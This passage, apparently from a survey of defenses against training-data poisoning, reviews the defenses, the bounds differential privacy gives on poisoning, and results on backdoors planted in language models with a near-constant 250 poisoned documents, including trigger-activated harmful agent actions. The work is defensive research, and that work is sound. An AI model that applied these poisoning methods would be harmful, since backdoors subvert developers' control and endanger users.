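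Liu and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can't break their defense, because an attacker would have to allow for too many combinations of random noise. This argument isn't convincing, because attackers already cope with random cropping and flipping by sampling a new variation at every step of preparing the poisons, and they could sample random noise the same way. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin suggest an adaptive attack on friendly noise as promising future work.

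The last row of the table shows Hong, Carlini and Kurakin's own method, which adds noise to each picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before training starts. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) also cleans pictures before training. It passes each one once through a network that can rebuild it only from a limited set of learned patterns, which removes much of the attacker's fine adjustment. Attacks succeeded at most 1.64% of the time, accuracy was between 91% and 95%, and the method ran about 50 times faster than diffusion. Both methods clean the data without changing the training procedure, so developers could combine them with any of the defenses above.

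### Training against simulated poisons

Adversarial training originally meant training on slightly altered inputs, to protect the finished model against them. Geiping and colleagues adapted it to poisons. Their ideal defender solves

$$\max_{\Delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t, y_t)}\Big[\min_{x_p} \mathcal{L}\big(x_t, y_t, \theta(x_p + \Delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is a target, $y_t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and θ(·) is the network trained on the given pictures. The attacker chooses poisons $x_p$ that make the wrong label likely, and the defender chooses changes Δ that make it unlikely. The defender doesn't know the real target, so it averages over many possible ones.

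Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm approximates it in every batch:

1. Split the batch at random, with each picture having a 75% chance of becoming a simulated poison. The remaining pictures serve as simulated targets.
2. Pick the most common label among the simulated poisons as the wrong label for the targets.
3. Run five steps of a known poisoning attack to adjust the simulated poisons.
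4. Train the network on the whole batch with the correct labels.

The simulated attacker has an advantage over a real one because it works on the network the developer is training, whereas a real attacker has to prepare poisons on a substitute.

Geiping and colleagues tested adaptive attackers wherever possible, letting them train their own network with the same defense. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching's success rate fell from 90% to 0% over 20 trials. The success rate of MetaPoison, an attack that simulates several steps of the victim's training, fell from 69.5% to 10%. When the developer retrained only the last layer of a network, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

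Training against one attack often protected against others. A network trained only against gradient matching completely resisted Bullseye Polytope in the last-layer setting. A hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded against it 3.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for an undefended network and 24.8% for a network trained against the hidden-trigger attack itself.

Patches were a different matter. In one test the attacker put either a noisy checkerboard or a Firefox logo on 5% of the training pictures:

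| Simulated patch in training | Success of checkerboard | Success of logo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Optimized to be as harmful as possible | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Piece of another picture | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on noise mostly helped against noise. Optimizing the patch took six hours and hardly helped, perhaps because five steps of optimization don't find the worst patch. Pasting in a piece of another picture, which is CutMix, worked best and took no longer than ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues point out that mixup and cutout are also special cases of their method, in which the simulated attacks are very simple.

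The full defense slows training and lowers accuracy. Training from scratch took 4 hours and 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. In the last-layer test, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 70% of the time when only half of each batch served as simulated poisons. Two filters did better than the full defense in that test, stopping every attack and keeping accuracy above 91% in less than ten minutes. The last-layer setting suits filters because the poisons gather around the target, but the result shows that robust training isn't always the stronger choice.

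Geiping and colleagues call their approach a general paradigm that can extend to future attacks, but they offer no theorem for this. The formula defines what a perfect defender would do, and there is no bound on how far five steps of one simulated attack fall short of it. The defender also has to assume a limit on how much the attacker changes each picture.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin worry that the defense could overfit to the simulated attack. They instead tested ordinary adversarial training, which failed against Bullseye Polytope. That failure isn't evidence against Geiping and colleagues' version, which did well against the same attack.

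### Dropping examples with isolated gradients

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* uses the finding, described earlier, that the gradients of effective poisons become unlike all others. Yang and colleagues tried different subsets of 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that only about 8% were needed for the attack to succeed on a network trained from scratch, so a defender could remove those 40 or so and leave the rest. For Bullseye Polytope poisons on a retrained network, about 90% were needed.

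Their method, EPIC, first trains normally for 10 to 30 epochs. Then, every few epochs, it picks a set S of representative examples from each class, chosen so that every example's gradient $g_i$ is close to that of some representative:

$$\min_{S} \sum_i \min_{j \in S} \|g_i - g_j\|$$

The representatives make up 10% to 30% of the data. EPIC assigns every other example to its nearest representative and permanently drops any representative with no examples assigned to it. To save time, it compares only the gradients at the network's last layer. Yang and colleagues present EPIC as robust training, while *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes it as a filter. It is both, since it evaluates individual examples but does so repeatedly during training.

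Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, EPIC with 20% representatives reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, and accuracy from 95.0% to 89.7%. With 10% representatives, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. Training time rose only from 78 minutes to between 95 and 110, because the smaller dataset offset much of the extra work. In a shorter test of 40 epochs, Geiping and colleagues' defense achieved similar results but took about two hours, compared with about 20 minutes for EPIC. EPIC was less effective against the backdoor attack Sleeper Agent, which still succeeded 11.6% of the time, down from 78.5%.

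EPIC comes with a theorem about training loss:

$$L_t \le (1-\eta\mu)^t L_0 + \frac{\rho\,(2G-\rho)}{2\mu}$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss after t steps, ρ is the largest change that dropping examples makes to the length of the total gradient, G is the greatest length of that gradient, and μ comes from an assumption that the gradient stays large wherever the loss is large. The theorem shows that training on the reduced dataset still lowers the loss nearly as far as training on the full dataset would. It contains no term for the attack, and it would also hold if EPIC dropped only clean pictures. The full dataset also includes the poisons, which the defender would prefer the network not to fit.

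An attacker who knows about EPIC would want poisons that resemble each other. Yang and colleagues argue that making such poisons is prohibitively difficult and may weaken the attack, but they didn't test this. Making them is easy in cruder attacks, such as the Steinhardt attack, which uses copies of three images. The copies of each image have identical gradients, so they would form large groups that EPIC would not drop.

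A recent independent test raises doubts about how EPIC works. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran it against gradient matching on CIFAR-10 at three attack strengths. The attack's success rate fell from between 75% and 100% to between 5% and 10%, which supports the original result. But EPIC dropped about 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, including fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons. Dropping the same number of pictures at random would have removed about 200 poisons.

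The attack may have failed because EPIC found precisely the few poisons that mattered, as Yang and colleagues would predict, or because losing so much data changed the training in ways the attacker hadn't expected. Training on a random 60% of the data would help distinguish these explanations, but Han and colleagues don't report such a test. They also found that Bullseye Polytope succeeded 30% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, with or without EPIC. EPIC dropped about 40,000 of the pictures and reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. Yang and colleagues had reported that EPIC cut the same attack's success rate on this dataset from 40% to zero, based on ten poisoned versions of the data.

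## What differential privacy proves about poisoning

The bound for DP-InstaHide was useless in practice because its ε was 25 at best and usually far higher. With a smaller ε, the same kind of bound can rule out real attacks. Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved the general version in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their bound applies to any private training algorithm, any dataset and any k poisons, and it weakens exponentially as k or ε grows.

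### The theorem

The attacker in the theorem knows the whole training set, the training algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise the algorithm will draw. The attacker can change, add or delete up to k records.

A cost function c(θ) describes what the attacker wants. It is low when the trained model θ suits the attacker. Since training is random, the attacker tries to minimize the average cost over all possible runs on the poisoned dataset D̃:

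$$J(\tilde D) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(M(\tilde D))\big]$$

The cost might be the squared distance between the model's parameters and some parameters the attacker would prefer. It might also be the model's loss on a few chosen inputs that carry the attacker's labels. Neither of these can be negative. For such costs, if M satisfies pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), then

$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

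where D is the clean dataset. With ε = 0.1, for example, an attacker with ten poisons can't reduce the cost below 37% of its clean value. Turned around, dividing the cost by τ takes at least (ln τ)/ε poisons. Halving it therefore takes at least seven poisons at ε = 0.1, but a single poison might be enough at ε = 1.

### From one record to k records

The proof starts with a single poison. For any number a, consider the set of all models whose cost is above a. This is a set of possible outcomes of training, so differential privacy applies to it:

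$$\Pr[c(M(D)) > a] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[c(M(\tilde D)) > a]$$

The average of a nonnegative quantity equals the integral, over all a from zero up, of the probability that the quantity exceeds a. Integrating both sides therefore turns the probabilities into average costs:

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty \Pr[c(M(D)) > a]\,da \le e^{\varepsilon}\int_0^\infty \Pr[c(M(\tilde D)) > a]\,da = e^{\varepsilon} J(\tilde D)$$

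So one poison can reduce the cost to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its clean value.

Introducing k poisons one at a time gives a chain of datasets from D to D̃, each differing from the one before in a single record. Each step multiplies the cost by at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$, so k steps multiply it by at least $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. The bound applies at every step because differential privacy holds for every pair of neighboring datasets, including pairs that are already partly poisoned.

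An attacker who wants the model to do badly on some inputs can use the negative of the loss on those inputs as the cost. The same argument shows that k poisoned records can raise the average loss to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times its clean value. Group privacy is the same result applied to the probability of an outcome instead of an average cost. It means that an algorithm that is ε-private for one record is kε-private for k records.

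### An example with two classes

Suppose a private classifier has to decide whether a picture shows a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Trained on clean data, it gets one particular stop sign wrong in 5% of training runs. With k poisons, the probability of an error is at most

$$0.05\,e^{k\varepsilon}$$

The right answer remains the likelier one as long as this is below one half, which requires kε < ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

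| ε | Bound with 1 poison | Bound with 2 poisons | Bound with 10 poisons | Most poisons with a bound below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 13.6% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 13.6% | Over 100% | 4 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 36.9% | Over 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 36.9% | Over 100% | Over 100% | 1 |
| 8 | Over 100% | Over 100% | Over 100% | 0 |

Even when the bound exceeds 100%, the theorem still limits how far poisoning can lower the probability of a correct answer, which starts at 95% and can't fall below $0.95\,e^{-k\varepsilon}$. At ε = 8 with one poison, the classifier must therefore be right in at least 0.03% of runs. This guarantee covers every possible attack, but it is too weak to reassure developers.

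The number of poisons the bound covers also depends on the starting probability. If the clean error were one in a million instead of 5%, the condition would be kε < 13.1, and the bound would cover 131 poisons at ε = 0.1, 13 at ε = 1 and one at ε = 8. The error would be 50,000 times rarer, but the bound would cover less than six times as many poisons at ε = 0.1. Attackers can also choose their targets. A classifier with a 5% average error rate may get a few unusual signs wrong in 40% of runs, and for those signs the bound covers two poisons at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 1.

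The table also makes the smaller budgets look better than they are, because it assumes the same clean error at every ε. Stronger privacy requires more noise, which usually raises the clean error.

### When δ is not zero

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, and its guarantee always comes with a positive δ. The theorem then needs an upper limit on the cost, $c_{max}$. Without one, adding δ to the probability at every level a from zero to infinity would make the integral infinite. With one, the extra term for a single poison is at most $c_{max}\delta$, and for k poisons the result is

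$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{c_{max}\,\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{c_{max}\,\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative.

The bound with δ is weaker because it allows the cost to reach zero after a finite number of poisons. Under pure differential privacy, the cost can become very small but never zero, whatever the attacker does. For example, with ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, a clean cost of 0.5 and a maximum cost of 1, the pure bound after 12 poisons is about 0.000003, while the bound with δ is zero.

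For the probability of an outcome that the attacker wants to make more likely, Jagielski and colleagues give the matching form of group privacy:

$$\Pr[M(\tilde D) \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

The first poison adds δ to the last term, and each later poison multiplies that term by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another δ. In the stop sign example with 23 poisons at ε = 0.1, a δ of 0.00001 raises the bound only from 49.87% to 49.96%. δ matters much more for backdoors, where a cleanly trained model might never show the unwanted behavior. The first term is then zero, and the δ term alone determines how many poisons the bound covers.

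A single pair of ε and δ gives only part of what an analysis of DP-SGD can establish. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets tighter bounds by using the whole curve of valid pairs.

### What the bound compares

As Jagielski and Oprea objected, the theorem compares the poisoned model only with a private model trained on clean data, and that model may itself be inaccurate. For example, an algorithm that ignores its training data and answers by coin toss satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. No number of poisoned examples can make it less accurate, but it is wrong half the time even without them.

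The bound also applies to probabilities over training runs, whereas a developer usually deploys one model. In the stop sign example at ε = 1, two poisons can raise the error probability to at most 36.9%, but the developer can't use the theorem to determine whether the deployed model misreads the sign. If it does, it may well do so every time. A developer who retrains every month on the same poisoned data gives the attacker a new chance each month.

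Within these limits, the guarantee covers every attack with k poisons, including adaptive ones. It also covers anything people later do with the model, as long as they don't use the private training data again. If a company fine-tunes a private model on clean data and builds an agent on top of it, the same bound applies to the probability that the agent misbehaves because of the original k poisons.

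### Attacks on private models

Ma, Zhu and Hsu also tried to attack private models to see how close an attacker could get to the bound. They used logistic regression and ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large parameters. They made the models private with either objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss, or output perturbation, which adds noise to the parameters after normal training.

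The attack picks k records and adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step it draws fresh noise, computes how a small change to a record would change the private model, and moves the record in the direction that lowers the attacker's objective function. After each step it keeps the features and labels within their permitted range, since a record with absurd values would be easy to spot.

The best version of the attack picks the records by first solving an easier problem, in which it can change every record but each change is penalized. It then selects the k records that it changed most. A simpler version attacks the model as if it had no noise, and generally did worse.

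The main test used 317 artificial two-dimensional points, with 20 to 100 poisons and a strong privacy setting of ε = 0.1. The attacks got stronger as the number of poisons grew, and ten poisons had little effect. When the attacker aimed for specific model parameters, the attacker's objective (lower is better for the attacker) was 3.43 with ten poisons and 1.20 when the attacker could change all 317 points.

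The attacks also worked on real data. In a dataset of 310 orthopedic patients, the attacker wanted the model to classify a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal. At ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the average loss on the attacker's labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, the attacker wanted a high rating for one of the worst. Poisoning 100 of the wines, about 6%, considerably reduced the loss on the attacker's target rating, even though the model was private at ε = 1.

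In every test, the attack reduced the cost by less than the bound allows. With 100 poisons at ε = 0.1, the theorem would allow the attacker to divide a nonnegative cost by about 22,000. In the test with specific parameters, the cost was still 1.20 after the attacker changed every point. The published version of *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* concludes that differential privacy seems to be a substantially stronger defense in practice than in theory.

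Ma, Zhu and Hsu suggest that the attack may be too weak, or that the bound is loose because it uses only the privacy guarantee and ignores how the algorithm learns. For the attack on parameters, a loose bound must be part of the explanation, because the random noise keeps moving the model away from any fixed target. The average squared distance to the target therefore can't get close to zero, even if the attacker controls all the data.

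No better proof could close the gap for all private algorithms, though. An algorithm that chooses between two answers at random satisfies ε-differential privacy if each record can change the odds of the wrong answer by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If such an algorithm is wrong 5% of the time on clean data, the odds start at 1 to 19. At ε = 0.1, 30 poisons that each raise the odds by the full factor make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. The theorem guarantees safety up to 23 poisons, which is only slightly below the true limit. A much better bound for DP-SGD would have to use a property other than its privacy.

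The attacks by Jagielski and colleagues suggest how much room there is between the proven bound and what poisoning achieves in practice. They used the theorem to measure privacy. If k poisons make some outcome r times as likely, the algorithm's ε must be at least (ln r)/k, so a successful attack proves a limit on how private the algorithm is. They trained many models on clean data and many on poisoned data, counted how often the poisons' effect appeared in each group, and allowed for chance. With 500 runs on each dataset and 99% confidence, even a perfect attack with one poison can show only that ε is at least 4.54.

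For common DP-SGD settings, a poisoning attack designed around gradient clipping showed that the true ε is at least about a tenth of the proven value. If it were ten times smaller than proven, the guarantee would cover about twenty poisoned examples instead of two. However, the attack only had to leave a detectable trace in the model, which is easier than making the model fail on a target of the attacker's choice. Bounds on actual harm could therefore be loose by more than a factor of ten.

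### How many documents poison a language model

Whether a bound that covers a few dozen poisons is useful depends on how many poisons an attacker needs. For large language models, researchers used to express that number as a share of the training data. A tenth of a percent of a modern training set is an enormous amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text.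 They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. In these tests, an increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

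With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern also held for other attacks. In one, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter chat model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

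Some attacks may need more than 250 poisoned documents. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex behavior, in which the trigger makes an AI agent take a harmful action. The backdoor survived a full course of clean post-training and was stronger in larger models, but it appeared only rarely with 2,500 poisoned documents. *SilentCall* (2026) studied hidden actions that an attacker plants during fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a four-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data.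 Most successes came with about 1,000 or more.

For the theorem, needing more poisons is no advantage. A proof that protects against these attacks has to cover as many poisons as the attacks use:

| Attack | Poisons | ε needed if the clean probability is 5% | ε needed if it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| Hidden actions from fine-tuning (*SilentCall*) | 750 | 0.003 | 0.017 |
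| Harmful agent action (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 0.0009 | 0.005 |

The last two columns give the largest ε at which the bound stays below one half, ignoring δ. A clean model would hardly ever produce these behaviors, so the last column fits backdoors better. Even there, ε has to be about 0.05 or less. A positive δ would also have to be tiny, for instance below about one in ten million to cover 250 poisons at ε = 0.05.

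### A language model with a privacy guarantee

Google trained its one-billion-parameter model VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, instead of adding it during fine-tuning. The training data come from a collection of 13 trillion tokens. *VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is strict for a language model.

This guarantee covers one poisoned record if a clean model would do what the attacker wants 5% of the time, and six if it would do so one time in a million. If a clean model would never do so, only the δ term is left, and the guarantee covers twelve. With thirteen poisoned records, the bound exceeds 100% for any attack.

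A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a document. The developers joined short documents and split long ones to fill these sequences. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,680 tokens, so one of them would take up two or three sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee is still meaningful for one such document, which could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior to about 0.04% at most.

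But the training mixture could also repeat a document. Most source datasets contributed a document fewer than three times, though the maximum was seven. The guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate record. Seven copies of one long document would take up at least 14 sequences, so in the worst case the guarantee cannot cover even one poisoned web page.

With 250 such documents, the attacker would control at least 500 sequences, and the bound would allow the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. These would be about one in 25 million training sequences. To guarantee that an outcome with a 5% probability without them stays below 50% with them, ε would have to be below 0.0046, more than 400 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

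Even this count is optimistic for the defender. The guarantee compares training with a sequence to training with that sequence blanked out, so replacing an honest sequence with a poisoned one counts as two changes. Depending on how the developers pack the text, adding a document might also shift the boundaries of later sequences, and every altered sequence counts.

A guarantee for whole websites, like the user-level privacy described earlier, would count 250 poisoned pages on one site as a single change. But training would need more noise to reach the same ε, and an attacker could get around the guarantee by spreading the pages over 250 sites.

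With the same noise, batch size and number of steps, a larger dataset gives a smaller ε, because the algorithm uses each record less often. More data therefore favor private training if attackers need a near-constant number of poisons, since the ε required to stop them stays about the same. But VaultGemma's ε was still 2 with roughly 13 billion sequences to draw on.

VaultGemma was also less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. It scored 11.2% compared with 39.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 39.1% compared with 61.0% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The models differ in age and design as well, so privacy may not explain the whole difference.

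This doesn't show that 250 documents would plant a backdoor in VaultGemma. Souly and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy, and DP-SGD has stopped attacks at settings where the theorem did not rule them out, including the 67 poisoned sentences in *Amulet*. The VaultGemma team tested for memorization, not poisoning. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorized passages, whereas every non-private Gemma model they compared it with had memorized some. A guarantee about single sequences would lead one to expect this result, but an attacker with 250 documents has hundreds of sequences that all train the model toward the same behavior.

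## Why the settings that work in practice carry no proof

DP-SGD has stopped several attacks that its privacy guarantee doesn't rule out, including 67 poisoned sentences in *Amulet* and 500 poisoned photographs in the tests by Razmi and colleagues. A four-step argument explains why practice is so far ahead of proof:

1. A model stays accurate only if the noise is weak, and weak noise makes the privacy budget ε so large that the bound on poisoning is empty.
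2. Without the bound, the case for clipping and noise rests on the observation that poisoned gradients look different from clean ones. No theorem forces attackers to produce such gradients.
3. Tests on known attacks don't cover unknown ones.
4. Some limits apply to every defense, so a better training procedure can't remove them.

Steps 2 and 3 hold up well. Steps 1 and 4 are true, but of fewer cases than people tend to assume.

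### The privacy budget at settings that worked

Hong and colleagues didn't calculate ε, but they reported enough to work it out. They retrained their models on the poisoned data for 50 epochs with batches of 100. In each step where a poison appears, it shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C, while the noise has standard deviation σC. Someone who sees the noisy sum can compare how likely it would be with and without the poison. When the poison has its full push, the logarithm of that ratio averages

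$$\frac{C^2}{2(\sigma C)^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

At σ = 0.01 this is 5,000 per appearance. A poison appears about 50 times, which makes about 250,000 in total.

A privacy accountant does this sum properly. It allows for the fact that nobody outside knows which batches the record was in, and for unlucky runs up to a probability of δ. The usual one starts by computing the cost of one step for many values of a number α greater than 1:

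$$\rho(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[\big(1-q+q\,e^{(2z-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\big)^{\alpha}\Big]$$

Here q is the share of the dataset in each batch. For T steps, the budget is then

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha>1}\Big(T\rho(\alpha) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}\Big)$$

The table applies these formulas with δ = 0.00001. The last column gives the largest number of poisoned examples for which the bound stays below one half, assuming a clean model does what the attacker wants one time in a million.

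| Test by Hong and colleagues | σ | Attack success | Accuracy lost | ε | Poisons covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, one poison | 0.01 | 8.97% | Under 10% | About 440,000 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, one poison | 0.4 | 21% | 15% | About 40 | 0 |
| FashionMNIST, one poison | 0.8 | 0% | Under 10% | About 3 | 4 |
| Purchase-100, several poisons | 1 | 0% | 61% | About 5 | 2 |

These values are approximate, partly because the formula assumes that each example joins each batch independently at random, while many programs shuffle the data instead. The conclusion for the first two rows doesn't depend on these details. At ε = 40, the guarantee allows one poisoned example to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. Clipping without noise has an infinite ε, so it gives no bound.

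FashionMNIST is an exception to step 1. The model kept most of its accuracy, and one poisoned example could raise a failure rate of 0.0001% to at most about 0.003%. But the guarantee is weak for targets that a clean model already gets wrong 5% of the time, because even one poisoned example raises the bound on their failure rate to about 100%.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The noise was strong enough to ruin the model, and the guarantee still covers only two poisons.

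### A smaller budget still covers only a few poisons

Razmi and colleagues' model was also an exception, since it lost less than three points of accuracy at ε = 2. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it had little left to learn during private training. (The guarantee doesn't cover the ImageNet pictures, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who poisoned those.) The privacy budget was tight, but the attack used 500 poisons, and the bound is empty for that many because it allows them to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^{1000}$.

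The same goes for the language model in *Amulet*. Suppose a clean private model classifies 1% of the sentences containing the trigger the way the attacker wants, a reasonable guess given that the rate was 1.3% with six poisons at ε = 1. The bound then keeps the attack's average success below one half for up to three poisons, but the smallest attack tested used six. Covering 67 poisons would require an ε of about 0.06. When the noise is already strong, ε is roughly inversely proportional to σ, so this would take about 17 times as much noise.

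*Amulet* presents its results as following the pattern of the bound, because DP-SGD stopped small numbers of poisons but not large ones. The results fit that pattern only loosely. The bound depends on the product kε, so cutting ε from 8 to 1 should let the model withstand eight times as many poisons. In the tests, that cut had little effect, while using a tenth as many poisons had a large effect.

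Step 1 needs a correction, because some models do stay accurate at a meaningful ε, especially on easy tasks or when they start from a pretrained network. But no model in these tests stayed accurate while kε was small for the number of poisons that a realistic attack uses.

### A regularity that attackers can break

Apart from the bound, the main argument for DP-SGD is Hong and colleagues' finding that poisoned gradients differ from clean ones, and that the difference grows with the strength of the poison. If this held for every attack, an attacker could make a poison's gradient look ordinary only by making the poison weak.

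It can't hold for every attack, because the trade-off described earlier for logistic regression lets an attacker who can add enough examples make each poison's gradient as short as necessary. A theorem could at best bound the combined effect of a given number of poisons, which is what clipping does.

Clipping has also done well in tests partly because of the attacks researchers happened to use. Jagielski and colleagues found that earlier poisoning attacks performed poorly against clipping, even without noise. Those attacks relied on examples with large gradients, which ordinary training doesn't discourage. An attack that took clipping into account did much better. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the Steinhardt attack still worked against clipping, although it wasn't designed to.

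A theorem in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) shows how an effective poison can leave almost no trace in a related setting. Granziol studied detectors that measure how steeply a model's output changes with its input. DP-SGD clips a different gradient, which is taken with respect to the model's parameters. The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label by comparing an input with every training example and giving similar ones more weight. It can serve as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks.

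Granziol assumes that k poisons are nearly identical, share the same wrong label y, and outweigh all other examples near the input that carries the trigger. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, the poisons change the model's output for that input by

$$\Delta f = s\,y\,\frac{k}{N\lambda + k}$$

where s is the similarity between the input and the poisons, N is the number of training examples and λ sets how strongly the method resists fitting the data closely. Suppose Nλ is 100 and s is close to 1. Ten poisons then move the output about 9% of the way to the attacker's label, 100 move it halfway, and 1,000 move it 91% of the way.

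For a common choice of similarity, the squared steepness at that input is

$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2$$

where r is the distance between the input and the poisons, and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. As r shrinks, the steepness goes to zero but Δf doesn't. With ℓ = 1 and r = 0.1, the poisons have 99.5% of their full effect, while the squared steepness is only 1% of the squared effect. A detector that looks for steepness would miss them.

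Real networks seem to behave somewhat like this. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned, adding the trigger to pictures from other classes cut the distance between their average internal representation and the target class to 20% to 30% of its original value. Granziol didn't work out how much the remaining difference matters for the theory. The theorem shows that effective poisons don't have to stand out by at least one natural measure, but it doesn't show that such poisons would get past clipping.

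### What tests on known attacks can't settle

A proof gives an upper limit on the success rate of the worst possible attack, while a test gives only a lower limit, since the attacker could always use the attack from the test. For 67 poisons against *Amulet*'s language model at ε = 1, the lower limit is 2% and the upper limit is 100%. The true rate could be anywhere in between, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow the range. The lower limit can rise a lot, as it did for four-way mixup when attackers who prepared for it raised their success rate from 5% to 55%.

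Test results would be more reassuring if researchers had searched hard for the worst attack. To examine how thoroughly researchers search, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, read 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. About a third of the defenses change the training procedure, and most of the others work on the finished model.

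Most papers tested on about three datasets, and 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small and easy. In the paper's conclusion, 73% is instead the share that tested only on these two, which is a stronger claim than the one in its introduction. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The five most common attacks date from 2021 or earlier, and most of the triggers were visible patches on mislabeled pictures.

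About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, although the introduction describes such tests as almost absent. But the people who invented a defense usually run these tests themselves, and they have little reason to keep trying to break it after their first attempts fail.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 16 defenses with five attacks, four kinds of network and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing time.

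Good results on one dataset often didn't carry over to another. PDB, a defense that changes training, kept accuracy near 99% on MNIST and attack success rates below 10%, but couldn't finish on ImageNet-1K in a reasonable time. NAD, which repairs a trained model, was among the best defenses on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K. The only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K was Metasift, which selects clean data before training. It kept attack success rates at 1% or less, with accuracy between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, it left accuracy at around 12%, while some other defenses kept it above 60%.

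The type of network mattered too. Under Trap and Replace, another defense that changes training, attacks on CIFAR-100 succeeded about 7% of the time on one type of network and about 51% of the time on another. The share of poisoned data had a large effect on some defenses. Under Spectral Signatures, which filters out examples with unusual internal representations, attacks on CIFAR-100 succeeded 41% of the time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95% of the time when 20% was poisoned.

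The attacks that succeeded weren't always the stronger ones. One defense failed against BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack in the test, which succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-100. This undermines the common practice of testing a defense against the strongest known attack and assuming it will also stop weaker ones. The results also depended partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one configuration ten times, the attack's success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defenses.

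These results probably make the defenses look somewhat worse than they are, because Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings throughout and acknowledge that tuning would have helped several of them. But a developer who doesn't know whether there is an attack can't tune against it. Razmi and colleagues likewise note that the clipping norm in DP-SGD is hard to set well without knowing the attack.

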